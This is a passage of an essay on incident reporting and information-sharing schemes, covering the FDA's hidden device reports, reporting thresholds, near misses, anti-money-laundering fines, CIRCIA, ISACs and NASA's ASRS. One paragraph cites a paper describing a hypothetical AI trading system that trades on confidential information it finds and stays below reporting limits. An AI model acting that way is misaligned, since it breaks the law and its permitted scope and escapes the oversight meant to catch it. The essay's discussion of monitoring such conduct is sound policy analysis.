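Too much secrecy can leave people exposed to a danger that others have already reported. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He later searched the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of device failures and found nothing about the problem. But when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

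In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that manufacturers had reported thousands of malfunctions to a database that only the FDA could see. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports, so surgeons could see fewer than one in a hundred of the reports.

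From 1997 the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, though deaths still had to go into the public database. It did this to reduce the load on its roughly 15 reviewers, who received thousands of device reports a month, many nearly identical, and not to protect manufacturers' identities. Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the summaries let reviewers concentrate on new and less understood risks, and that product labels often already described the known ones.

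That was a reasonable way to save the reviewers' time, but it did not require hiding the totals. Surgeons may not know about a problem that the FDA knows well. Even a former FDA commissioner told KFF Health News that the programme was unfamiliar. Doctors who searched the public database had no sign that anything was missing, so they could easily mistake a lack of reports for evidence that a device was safe. A former manager at a device company said sales staff could exploit this by showing doctors only the public reports.

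In 2017 the FDA began requiring manufacturers still in the programme to file a quarterly public report of how many events they were summarising. The details stayed hidden. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reports that the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018. The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the old reports. KFF Health News put their number at 5.7 million, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put it at more than 6 million. The FDA also reviewed the safety of surgical staplers, and by October 2021 had increased its oversight of them and issued new guidance.

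Publishing the reports earlier would have shown that the failure in Pittsburgh was not a freak event, but it would not have told Kwazneski which stapler to avoid. Shuren warned that device reports can be incomplete, duplicated or unverified, and a count of failures means little without the number of times surgeons used the device.

In CircleID, Accascina proposes that, by default, reports stay confidential and their lessons are made public. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The organisation involved could correct errors and point out risks, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe. Under this rule, the FDA could still have accepted summaries from manufacturers, but it would have had to record why surgeons could not see the totals and justify that decision again when the exception expired.

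## Which events are reported, and when

Every sharing mechanism needs a threshold, a rule for which events people should report. If the threshold is too high, the recipient learns of a danger only after somebody has been hurt, and if it is too low, useful warnings are hard to find among the trivial ones.

### Four kinds of threshold

A reporting threshold can depend on an event's consequences, whether the event appears on a list, how the system behaved, or whether somebody is worried. The table applies each kind of threshold to a water company whose software controls how much chlorine goes into the supply.

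| Threshold | Instruction to the company | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Report if anybody falls ill | An overdose that an engineer stops before the water leaves the plant |
| Listed event types | Report a pump failure, a contaminated tank or a break-in | A software fault that nobody thought to put on the list |
| System behaviour | Report if chlorine goes above a set limit | A contaminant that the sensors don't measure |
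| Anything of concern | Report whatever worries you | A daily fault that staff now regard as normal |

An outcome threshold is the easiest to enforce, because deaths and hospital admissions are recorded elsewhere. But it makes reporting depend partly on luck, since the same overdose in a water supply is reportable if people drink the water but not if they happen to be away.

A list of reportable events is easy for busy staff to follow, but it can include only the failures its writers have thought of. This matters more for a new technology than for water pumps, which have failed in familiar ways for a century.

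A behaviour threshold can catch a problem before it hurts anybody, and a computer can apply it automatically. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, propose one for AI systems that trade on financial markets. Regulators would report to a shared database trades that moved a price by more than 5%, or trading volume by more than 20% from its 30-day average. The paper also describes an AI system that finds confidential information in a folder and trades on it. Such a trade would probably be illegal, but a small one could stay below both limits.

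An open invitation to report is the approach most likely to reveal unexpected problems, and ASRS comes close to it. But an open invitation may also attract ordinary complaints, and Wei and Heim warn that complaints about products could overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. They consider it unclear which approach would suit AI.

### Why collect near misses

If Massachusetts General Hospital had collected reports only of serious harm from its MRI scans, it would have received fewer than two a year. Mansouri, Aran and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI*, found 1,290 incident reports from 362,090 scans over six and a half years. Two described a death and eight described major or permanent harm. Another 307 described minor or temporary harm, and 969, or 75%, described none. (Wei and Heim, citing the same study, give the harmless share as 82%.)

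Some of the harmless incidents could have been serious. Nearly a third of the reports concerned orders for scans. Applied Radiology's *Improving quality* gives one example of failing to ask whether a patient had metal in their body. The scanner's magnet can move that metal. If a hospital receives reports of harmless cases in which nobody asked, it can fix its order form before a patient with a metal fragment in the eye is scanned.

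A near miss can also show what prevented an accident. If a technician prevented it by asking an extra question, for example, the hospital can make that question routine. Wei and Heim cite work from 1999 which found that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events.

Near misses are useful, but their ratio to harmful events varies too much to apply one sector's figure to another. The safety engineer H. W. Heinrich estimated in 1931 that for every industrial accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Even within healthcare, *The Role and Value of Incident Reporting in Radiology* (2015) gives estimates ranging from 3 to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Using that range, an AI company that knew of ten harmful incidents could predict between 30 and 3,000 near misses.

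The mix of reports also varies between hospitals:

- *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* found that 782 of 1,973 reported incidents, or 40%, caused no harm.
- At one South African hospital, 27.5% of 200 reports described near misses or other harmless incidents, according to *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*.
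- *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* classed 25% of 7,287 reports as near misses.

The hospitals used different categories, and their staff probably had different reporting habits, so luck alone is unlikely to explain why Boston's patients appeared to fare better. In Austria, for example, hospital staff very rarely report errors that harmed nobody, according to *Patient safety culture in Austria and recommendations of evidence-based instruments*. A low share of near misses may therefore mean only that staff don't report them.

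The true ratio would differ between sectors even if everyone reported everything. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all handle a prescription, so there are several chances to catch a mistake and turn it into a near miss. There are far fewer chances to catch a mistaken payment that leaves a bank account as soon as somebody presses a button.

### Mandatory and voluntary reports

Wei and Heim found that, across the industries they studied, legal duties to report mostly cover serious harm, while systems for reporting near misses tend to be voluntary.

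One reason is that an authority can rarely discover a hidden near miss. The $500,000 fine in the earlier example persuaded the software firm to report because the firm had a one-in-ten chance of being found out. If only two engineers know about the event and that chance is one in a hundred, the expected fine falls to $5,000. The firm stays silent, and the duty mostly burdens firms that would have reported anyway. Punishing somebody for a mistake that hurt nobody is also hard to justify, and Wei and Heim found a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be penalised.

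A voluntary system can still capture nearly all events when people have little to fear from reporting them. Wei and Heim cite a US study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the aviation regulator, although reporting was primarily voluntary. Pilots are not blamed for these collisions, and a dent in the wing is hard to overlook.

Cyberattacks can be embarrassing to report, and the US government long relied on companies to do so voluntarily. Attacks such as those on SolarWinds, a software supplier, and Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel, raised concerns that too many attacks were going unreported. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes how these concerns led Congress to pass a reporting law in 2022.

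Reporting schemes commonly require reports of severe events and invite reports of the rest. EU Regulation 376/2014 does this for civil aviation. A separate implementing regulation lists the events that staff must report, and each organisation must also accept voluntary reports of anything else that could endanger safety. The compulsory list includes both collisions and near collisions, so a legal duty can extend to near misses. Such a duty is more practical in aviation than in most industries, because radar or another crew may reveal a near collision that a pilot does not report.

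Wei and Heim argue that AI would also need voluntary reporting channels, because severe harm is rare and knowledge of smaller problems may be scattered among users, outside researchers and several companies.

### Deadlines

Reporting an incident within hours can warn others while the danger continues, but the reporter may know little more than that something is wrong. After a month, the reporter may be able to explain the cause, but the report may come too late to protect anyone.

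Phased deadlines let authorities get both an early warning and a full account. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, a company that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If hackers get into a power company on a Friday night, the authority can alert other power companies on Saturday, before investigators have worked out how the hackers got in. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe AI incidents, and the EU's AI Act allows an incomplete first report.

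Each stage of phased reporting takes time from people who may still be fighting the attack. An authority also has to follow up with companies that send the first notice and then stop reporting.

The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. If the deadline runs from the date of the incident, a company that discovers a break-in six months later has already missed it. Most rules therefore start the deadline when the company becomes aware of the incident. But that gives managers a reason not to investigate too closely, which is why ASRS counts its ten days from when the pilot knew or should have known about the incident.

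### How companies avoid a threshold

Vague definitions make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim give the example of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. During investigations, carmakers denied that defects existed, answered requests for information in misleading and confusing language, and argued that the problems were not safety-related. One carmaker did this and later issued a voluntary recall for the problems NHTSA had identified.

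The word "defect" is part of the problem, because people can disagree about what it covers. If a car's engine cuts out at traffic lights, an engineer might call that a defect while a lawyer calls it an inconvenience. A rule that required reporting every complaint of an engine stopping while the car was in use would leave less room for dispute.

But a precise rule can also have a gap. Some US states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted. This exemption seems sensible only if the thief can't decrypt the data, but according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, companies also failed to report breaches in which the thief had taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell in states that closed the gap.

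People can also avoid a precise reporting threshold by staying just below it. US banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000, so money launderers split large sums into smaller deposits. In 1996 the US government therefore also required banks to report any activity they considered suspicious. It left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around it.

A vague rule gave carmakers a reason to report too little, because reading it narrowly protected them from recalls. Banks, however, report on their customers rather than themselves and risk a fine for failing to report one, so a vague rule gave them a reason to report too much.

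### When higher fines produce worse information

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows how fines for failing to report can make reports less useful. The name comes from the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when there was a real wolf. The model follows a money transfer through five steps:

1. The transfer is money laundering with probability α.
2. The bank can pay m to check the transfer. Checking gives it a signal, high or low, which is right with probability δ.
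3. The bank can pay c to report a transfer that it has checked. The authority sees that there is a report but can't tell how suspicious the bank was.
4. The authority decides how hard to investigate. Its effort, I, is the probability that it discovers the truth.
5. If it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

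Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering (α = 0.1), and its signal is right 90% of the time (δ = 0.9). The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the 900 innocent ones. The other 820 transfers give a low signal, and ten of them are laundering. So a transfer with a high signal has a 50% chance of being laundering, while one with a low signal has a 1.2% chance.

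The authority puts more effort into more suspicious transfers. If q is the probability of laundering, V the value of a prosecution and k a measure of how costly investigation is, the authority chooses its effort, I, to maximise qVI − kI², which gives I = qV/2k. If V/2k is 1.64 and the bank reports only the high signals, the authority has an 82% chance of discovering the truth about a reported transfer and a 2% chance for an unreported one.

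The bank then has to decide what to do with a low signal. It reports the transfer if the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report:

q × I × F > c

If c is $100, the bank reports everybody once the fine F is above about $417,000, because the left side, 1.2% × 2% × F, is then more than $100.

The fine can also be too low. If checking costs $18 a transfer, a bank that checks every transfer and reports the 18% with high signals spends an average of $36 per transfer. This protects it from a fine only for the 9% of transfers where it catches a launderer, and the authority would have discovered only 2% of those. The fine must therefore be at least $20,000 to make checking worthwhile. The table shows the results for one fine below this range, one inside it and one above it.

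| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that concern laundering | Launderers the authority discovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Checks nothing | 0 | – | 16 |
| $100,000 | Reports high signals | 180 | 50% | 74 |
| $500,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 16 |

Raising the fine from $100,000 to $500,000 produces more than five times as many reports, but the authority discovers 58 fewer launderers. It learns the truth about 164 transfers in both cases. With the lower fine, the bank had found most of those transfers suspicious, but with the higher fine the authority in effect chooses transfers at random and does no better than if the bank had reported nothing.

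Takáts proposes lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $25 fee would be enough to stop banks from reporting transfers with a low signal. Each report would then cost the bank $125, while the expected fine for not reporting such a transfer is $122 when F is $500,000. An authority could return the fees to the banks as a group, because the fee works by making each extra report cost the bank money.

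The model also suggests that fines should fall when the crime becomes more harmful, whereas most legislators would raise them. If the value of a prosecution rose by 20%, the authority would investigate unreported transfers harder, and the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would fall from $410,000 to about $342,000. A $400,000 fine that worked well before would now lead the bank to report every transfer and overwhelm the authority.

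US figures up to 2004 are consistent with this account. Fines by FinCEN, the Treasury unit that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports defensively, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Institutions also reported innocent people; one bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

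These are national totals, and prosecutions depend on many things besides bank reports, so they don't prove that the extra reports caused the damage. Better evidence from Italy suggests that more pressure can instead improve reporting, at least where the pressure starts from a moderate level. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections with banks that had not been inspected. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. The model also predicts this improvement, since raising the fine from $1,000 to $100,000 helps.

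Governments have also tried changing the threshold instead of the fine. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US and Europe moved from fixed rules towards asking banks to judge the risk of each case, partly to reduce useless reports.

Overload is less likely when companies report their own failures, because each report may expose them to blame. It becomes more likely if reporting protects the sender from punishment. Some railroads complained that employees were filing C3RS reports to escape discipline.

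### Several duties for one incident

Even an authority that sets a sensible threshold may be adding to many existing reporting requirements. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. No company is subject to all of them, but many are subject to several. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of a GAO panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

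When agencies have different reporting rules, companies have to do more work to report an incident, but nobody gets more information. Staff at an electricity company might spend the first day of an attack working out whether it counts as "significant" for one agency and "substantial" for another. The agencies then receive accounts of the same attack in different formats and may count it more than once.

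Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, partly to give CISA more complete information about cyber incidents. Once its rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. For example, if a covered water company concludes at 9am on Monday that criminals have locked its computers, and pays them at noon on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Wednesday and the attack by 9am on Thursday.

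CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. Many commenters wanted it to cover fewer organisations, require less work and fit better with other federal rules. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

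CIRCIA could reduce duplicate reporting or add a forty-sixth requirement. The Act lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has already given another agency substantially similar information within a similar time, but only if CISA and that agency have agreed to share it. The benefit therefore depends on how many agencies sign agreements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that contractors who handle certain sensitive government information will soon face another requirement, to report breaches within 72 hours.

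The US already has a simpler arrangement for some physical accidents. A company that spills oil or derails a train can call the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which, as Wei and Heim describe, passes the report to the agencies that need it, such as the environmental or rail regulator. The company has to make only one call, and the agencies can keep their separate powers and interests.

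## Membership, reciprocity and funding

Companies also share information about attacks directly with each other through voluntary groups, which must decide whom to admit, what members must contribute and who pays. Members may withhold sensitive information if a group admits everyone, but admitting only a few trusted companies leaves the rest without warnings.

### How an ISAC works

The usual information-sharing group in the US is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which goes back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, signed by President Clinton in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the banks, pipelines and telephone networks that an attacker might target, so the directive encouraged them to set up a centre that would collect reports, remove identifying details and pass the results to industry and government. It left the design to the companies, and each industry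 built its own centre instead of the single one the directive described.

The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999. Banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms can join if they show that they are eligible and accept its operating rules. Dues rise with firm size and pay for a staff of analysts. In 2003 the US Treasury paid $2 million for an upgrade meant to help FS-ISAC reach the whole industry. In 2014 US bank regulators recommended that institutions of all sizes join. Such a recommendation gives a small bank a reason to pay dues even if it doubts it will learn much.

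Suppose a regional bank that belongs to FS-ISAC has one security officer. On most days the officer reads the overnight alerts and blocks the addresses they list, but shares nothing. One morning, another member asks whether anyone else has received a fake invoice in a certain supplier's name. The officer finds the same invoice in the bank's email and replies with the address it came from. FS-ISAC's analysts combine the two reports with a third, conclude that one attacker was behind all three incidents, and warn the other members.

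Members share information faster in a crisis. In September 2012 attackers began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic to stop customers logging in. FS-ISAC raised the industry's threat level from "elevated" to "high", and banks under attack could describe the traffic to those that were not. US prosecutors later counted 46 victims, most of them financial companies, and at least 176 days of attacks. FS-ISAC could not stop the attacks, since each bank had to adjust its own defences, but a bank attacked in December could start with filters that another had tried in October.

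ISACs also share threat information with each other through a national council. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* cites these links to argue that the government does not need to create a separate ISAC for AI.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016 the US government launched a free alternative, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA runs. Participants' computers use it to send and receive technical details of threats, such as the address of a malicious server, in real time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that use AIS. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

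| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants halved in 2021. According to The Record, the inspector general's 2024 report attributed this partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. The lack of a strategy better explains why few organisations joined than why half the participants left within a year. The number of indicators collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million of them, stopped sharing them over security concerns that the report did not specify.

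The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one source. A cybersecurity platform joined that March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, supplying 83% of the one for federal agencies and 89% of the one open to all participants. All other sources together supplied at most about 2.3 million. AIS still had only about a third as many participants as in 2020. If the platform left, the total could fall as far as it did in 2022.

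AIS is free for participants and costs CISA about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. This figure overstates the cost per organisation protected, because some participants are ISACs that can pass the indicators on. The usefulness of the indicators is unclear. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten that replied, all private organisations, found AIS useful. But participants who no longer follow AIS are unlikely to answer a survey about it. An earlier report from the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information even as participation grew.

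CISA began work on a new recruitment strategy in September 2024. A year later it had no near-term plans to close AIS, but it agreed to weigh the costs against the benefits by June 2026.

AIS's experience suggests that free access and legal protection are not enough to keep a sharing group together. FS-ISAC charges its members, but it also gives them analysts to call and counterparts they know at other banks. These contacts are a plausible reason for the difference, but the inspector general did not compare the two.

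### Who contributes

In most groups, outsiders can't easily count who shares information and who only reads it. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition was an exception, because researchers joined it openly and tracked it. A security specialist at Sophos started the coalition in March 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to stop criminals exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join, and the group published a free list of malicious websites to block. The coalition had over 4,000 members within three months, and by May computers at more than 60,000 internet addresses were downloading the list.

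*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition had accepted 738 people into its main channel for submitting threats, but only 47 of them submitted any. Ten people made 90% of the contributions. Only 5% of the websites that members submitted through the channel reached the published list, where they made up 1.2% of the entries. Security companies supplied nearly all the other entries.

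Most of the volunteers' submissions failed an automated check that required at least ten established scanners to have already flagged the site. The check kept legitimate websites off the list, but it also rejected sites that nobody else had noticed, which the volunteers were best placed to add.

The list still added something, because about four in ten of its entries either gave defenders early warning or were never dealt with elsewhere. Someone had already taken down or blocked the other 58% before the coalition listed them. Only 25% of the sites related to COVID-19 had faced any earlier action, but those sites made up between 1.4% and 3.6% of the list, so only 1% to 3% of the entries were both new and about the pandemic.

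The effort also faded quickly. Activity peaked about a week and a half after launch, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day. The organisers had expected volunteers to have limited time. Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) describes how they narrowed the work to tasks volunteers could manage, such as the list, a weekly bulletin and online meetings, and left out more demanding work such as helping police shut down criminal operations.

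This concentration seems to be normal. Bouwman and colleagues cite PhishTank, a volunteer project that collects fraudulent websites, where the top ten contributors made 70% of the submissions. AIS depended first on one federal agency and then on one company. Anyone starting a sharing group should therefore expect a few members to supply most of the information and plan for one of them leaving.

Most members share nothing, possibly because they have nothing to share rather than because they are withholding what they know. A hospital that joined the coalition to protect its staff, for example, may never have discovered a malicious website itself.

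### Small groups and wide coverage

Each new member can contribute a warning, but it can also leak one. Suppose each recipient of a report has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With n recipients, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of a leak is 0.7% with seven recipients, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The software firm in the earlier example would report a break-in only if this chance was below 1%, so it would tell at most ten other members. In practice, most reports could be shared more widely because leaking them would do far less than $1 million of damage, but the most sensitive reports are often the most useful.

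In May 2026, eight large US telecom companies formed a small group, the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC). The founders of the non-profit were AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo, and their chief information security officers make up its board, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had recently broken into nine telecom providers.

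The telecom industry already had an ISAC, which dates from 1984 and is part of the federal government. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government's role had made some companies reluctant to share sensitive data. He said staff reviewed messages more carefully when officials would read them, and companies had held back signs of minor activity that turned out to be part of something bigger. Without government involvement, Clancy said, members could be "a little more raw and early". AT&T's Rich Baich, who chairs the new ISAC's board, gave a second reason for forming it in IT Brew's *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*, saying the old body's remit was too broad. The old body also handles physical hazards, which is partly why the eight companies will stay in it.

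C2 ISAC therefore offers its members a narrower subject and a smaller audience, but it covers less of the industry. T-Mobile once found SIM boxes, which criminals use to send spam calls and messages, on its network. The server controlling a SIM box may be on another company's network, so neither company can see the whole operation alone. If the other company is a small regional carrier, it is not in C2 ISAC. The telecom regulator warned in January 2026 that ransomware had disrupted small and medium-sized communications companies, the kind that C2 ISAC leaves out. Clancy acknowledged that C2 ISAC won't be fully effective until it has more members, but the group had set no timetable for admitting them.

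C2 ISAC plans to reduce this drawback by sharing in two stages. Members will talk freely among themselves, then pass the useful parts to the government, and Baich expects to publish some recommended practices. This could give small carriers most of the benefit without showing them the raw discussion. However, somebody at the eight companies has to find time to write the version for outsiders, and they get little in return. The group was due to start work in June 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the plan works.

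Leaving out small organisations can create a serious gap, because they are often the easiest to attack. Starks (2026) reports in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* that the head of the water industry's ISAC named poor security at smaller utilities as one of the sector's main weaknesses.

### When public funding ends

Governments can pay for small organisations to take part, as the US government did for about two decades through the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, public schools, hospitals and utilities. Membership was free, and close to 19,000 organisations belonged. The federal agreement was worth $48.5 million a year, or roughly $2,600 a member, and paid for warnings as well as services such as network monitoring and help during an attack.

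In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut $10 million from MS-ISAC's funding, calling the work redundant, and the remaining funding ended on 30 September. The department also barred state and local governments from spending federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership. MS-ISAC's parent, the non-profit Center for Internet Security, spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running, and MS-ISAC began charging members.

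The cheapest membership costs $1,495 a year and covers any organisation with a budget below $25 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This fee is about 0.5% of the budget for a village that spends $300,000 a year, but only 0.006% for a town that spends $24 million. Alternatively, a state can buy a membership that covers all its local governments.

By the time the funding ended, about 2,000 local governments had signed up, and about two-thirds of states said membership was too expensive. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reported around 3,000 individual members in February 2026. Sixteen states and territories had bought statewide membership or were about to, and eight more states had paid for their own agencies only. In November, the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) still reported sixteen statewide memberships. Far more than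 3,000 organisations have access, because one statewide membership can cover hundreds of towns and school districts. A village in a state without statewide membership has to buy its own membership or go without access.

The head of the Center for Internet Security argued that local governments' willingness to pay proved the service was not redundant. That reasoning implies that governments that declined to pay did not value the service enough, but many may have lacked the money. A member of MS-ISAC's executive committee expected that the places most in need of help would find it hardest to pay.

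The departures could also affect the members who stayed, since fewer members means fewer reports. The centre's head conceded in 2025 that quality might drop slightly. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security later maintained that automation and new data sources had made up for the loss, although it has an interest in making that claim because it is trying to sell memberships.

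A Senate bill introduced by Mark Warner in June 2026 would restore MS-ISAC's annual funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). The grant rules have also loosened. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) explains that governments may buy individual services from a membership organisation but may not pay a fee that bundles several, because FEMA can't tell whether the price is reasonable. The Center for Internet Security has announced that the grants can now cover membership too.

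FS-ISAC also took public money, but used it for an upgrade, and its members could afford to pay for the service afterwards. Villages and school districts can't be expected to do the same. An ISAC for such organisations probably needs a permanent subsidy, ideally from more than one source, so that a single department can't end it within a year.

### Remedies for free-riding

Groups have several ways to discourage members from taking information without giving any, and each affects small members differently.

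| Remedy | Effect on free-riding | Effect on smaller members |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution rule | Members that supply nothing lose access | Excludes those with little to report, unless the quota depends on size |
| Tiered access | Members that pay or contribute get more, or get it sooner | They still get some warnings, but late |
| Fees | Members share the running costs but can still withhold information | Excludes the poorest, even if fees depend on size |
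| Public funding | None | They can join for free until the funding ends |

Contribution rules suit groups of security companies, which collect threat data as part of their business. The Cyber Threat Alliance is one such group, and *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026) describes Seceon as a "Contributing Member". Bouwman and colleagues point out that rules demanding reciprocity are a high barrier for anyone without enough to offer. If a group required 20 new malicious addresses a month, a bank with 50,000 staff might meet the quota from one morning's junk mail, while a credit union with 40 staff might not see 20 in a year. Members may also pad their contributions with trivial reports to meet a quota.

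The group could count other contributions from the credit union, such as confirming that it has seen a threat or saying whether a warning was useful. It could also collect the data automatically. The platform that joined AIS in 2024 passes on indicators as its customers supply them, so even a small customer can contribute without extra work.

Tiered access often works through delay. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* says that organisations that don't pay can read finished reports about two weeks after members do, and security advisories typically within 72 hours. The centre later added a free tier, MS-ISAC Connect, which Route Fifty says will give anyone access to the data the centre generates. The centre also offers a free first year to organisations with budgets under $25 million that can't afford the fee.

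The harm done by a delay depends on the information. When Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 websites within four hours of their being added to the coalition's list, 71% were already unavailable. A website address that arrives two weeks late is therefore close to useless, whereas advice on how to configure a firewall may be just as useful by then. A group that wants to reward its contributors without endangering everyone else could delay the detailed analysis for non-contributors and release urgent warnings to all.

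Fees pay for analysts but do little to make members share. A member owes the same amount whether it reports or not, so the fee does not change the earlier inequality. But if a group charged $5,000 a year and took $500 off for each useful report, the discount would add $500 to the benefit of reporting. That could cover the time it takes to write up a routine attack, but it would not persuade a firm to reveal a break-in that could cost it $1 million in business.

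It may not be worth excluding members just because they share no information. Sending a warning to one more member takes almost no extra work, and that member's silence doesn't leave the others with less information. Exclusion makes more sense when a silent member increases the risk of a leak, or when the few members that supply most of the information would otherwise stop sharing it.

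## Analysing reports and giving something back

Members of a sharing group need warnings they can act on, which raw reports seldom provide. Someone has to judge how urgent a report is, ask the reporter for missing details, check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, and write up the findings for a particular reader. For example, an airport manager may need one fact this week, while a researcher may need 500 similar cases.

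### From a report to an alert

Most of the work at ASRS is reading reports. NASA says it received 408 per working day in 2023. After the first screening, most reports get only a broad category. In 2012 the Flight Safety Foundation reported that analysts had chosen about 13% of recent reports for the public database, partly because ASRS had no money to process more.

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on its two reporting systems, puts the cost of processing reports at about $3 million a year for each system, nearly all of it labour. At the report volumes NASA expected, that is about $24 a report for ASRS and $750 for C3RS, the rail system. C3RS spreads its fixed costs over far fewer reports, and its analysts often have to phone the reporter.

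An analyst can flag a hazard at any stage. Connell and Doyle (2013), who were then running ASRS, describe how staff call the reporter, search the database for similar incidents and choose how to pass the warning on. Staff send an Alert Bulletin for an urgent hazard and a For Your Information notice for a less urgent one, and they can also raise the hazard in a monthly call with the FAA. In February 2026 ASRS issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports it received.

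One of these notices concerned the airport at Charlotte, North Carolina. In October 2025 a ramp controller told an airline crew to taxi to a numbered spot, but the number was no longer on the pavement. The crew stopped and asked. The controller already knew that the markings no longer matched the charts, but the crew had found nothing about the change in the official notices to pilots. On 2 December ASRS sent the captain's account to the airport manager and an FAA office, with copies to pilots' unions, airline associations and the chart publisher Jeppesen. In the notice, NASA ASRS's *CLT Airport Taxiway Markings* (2025), staff warned that they could not judge whether the report was accurate or how serious the problem was, so an ASRS alert is a request to investigate.

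Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, describes an alert that led to a fix:

1. ASRS received a report that LED lights set into a runway were so bright that they impaired pilots' night vision just before touchdown.
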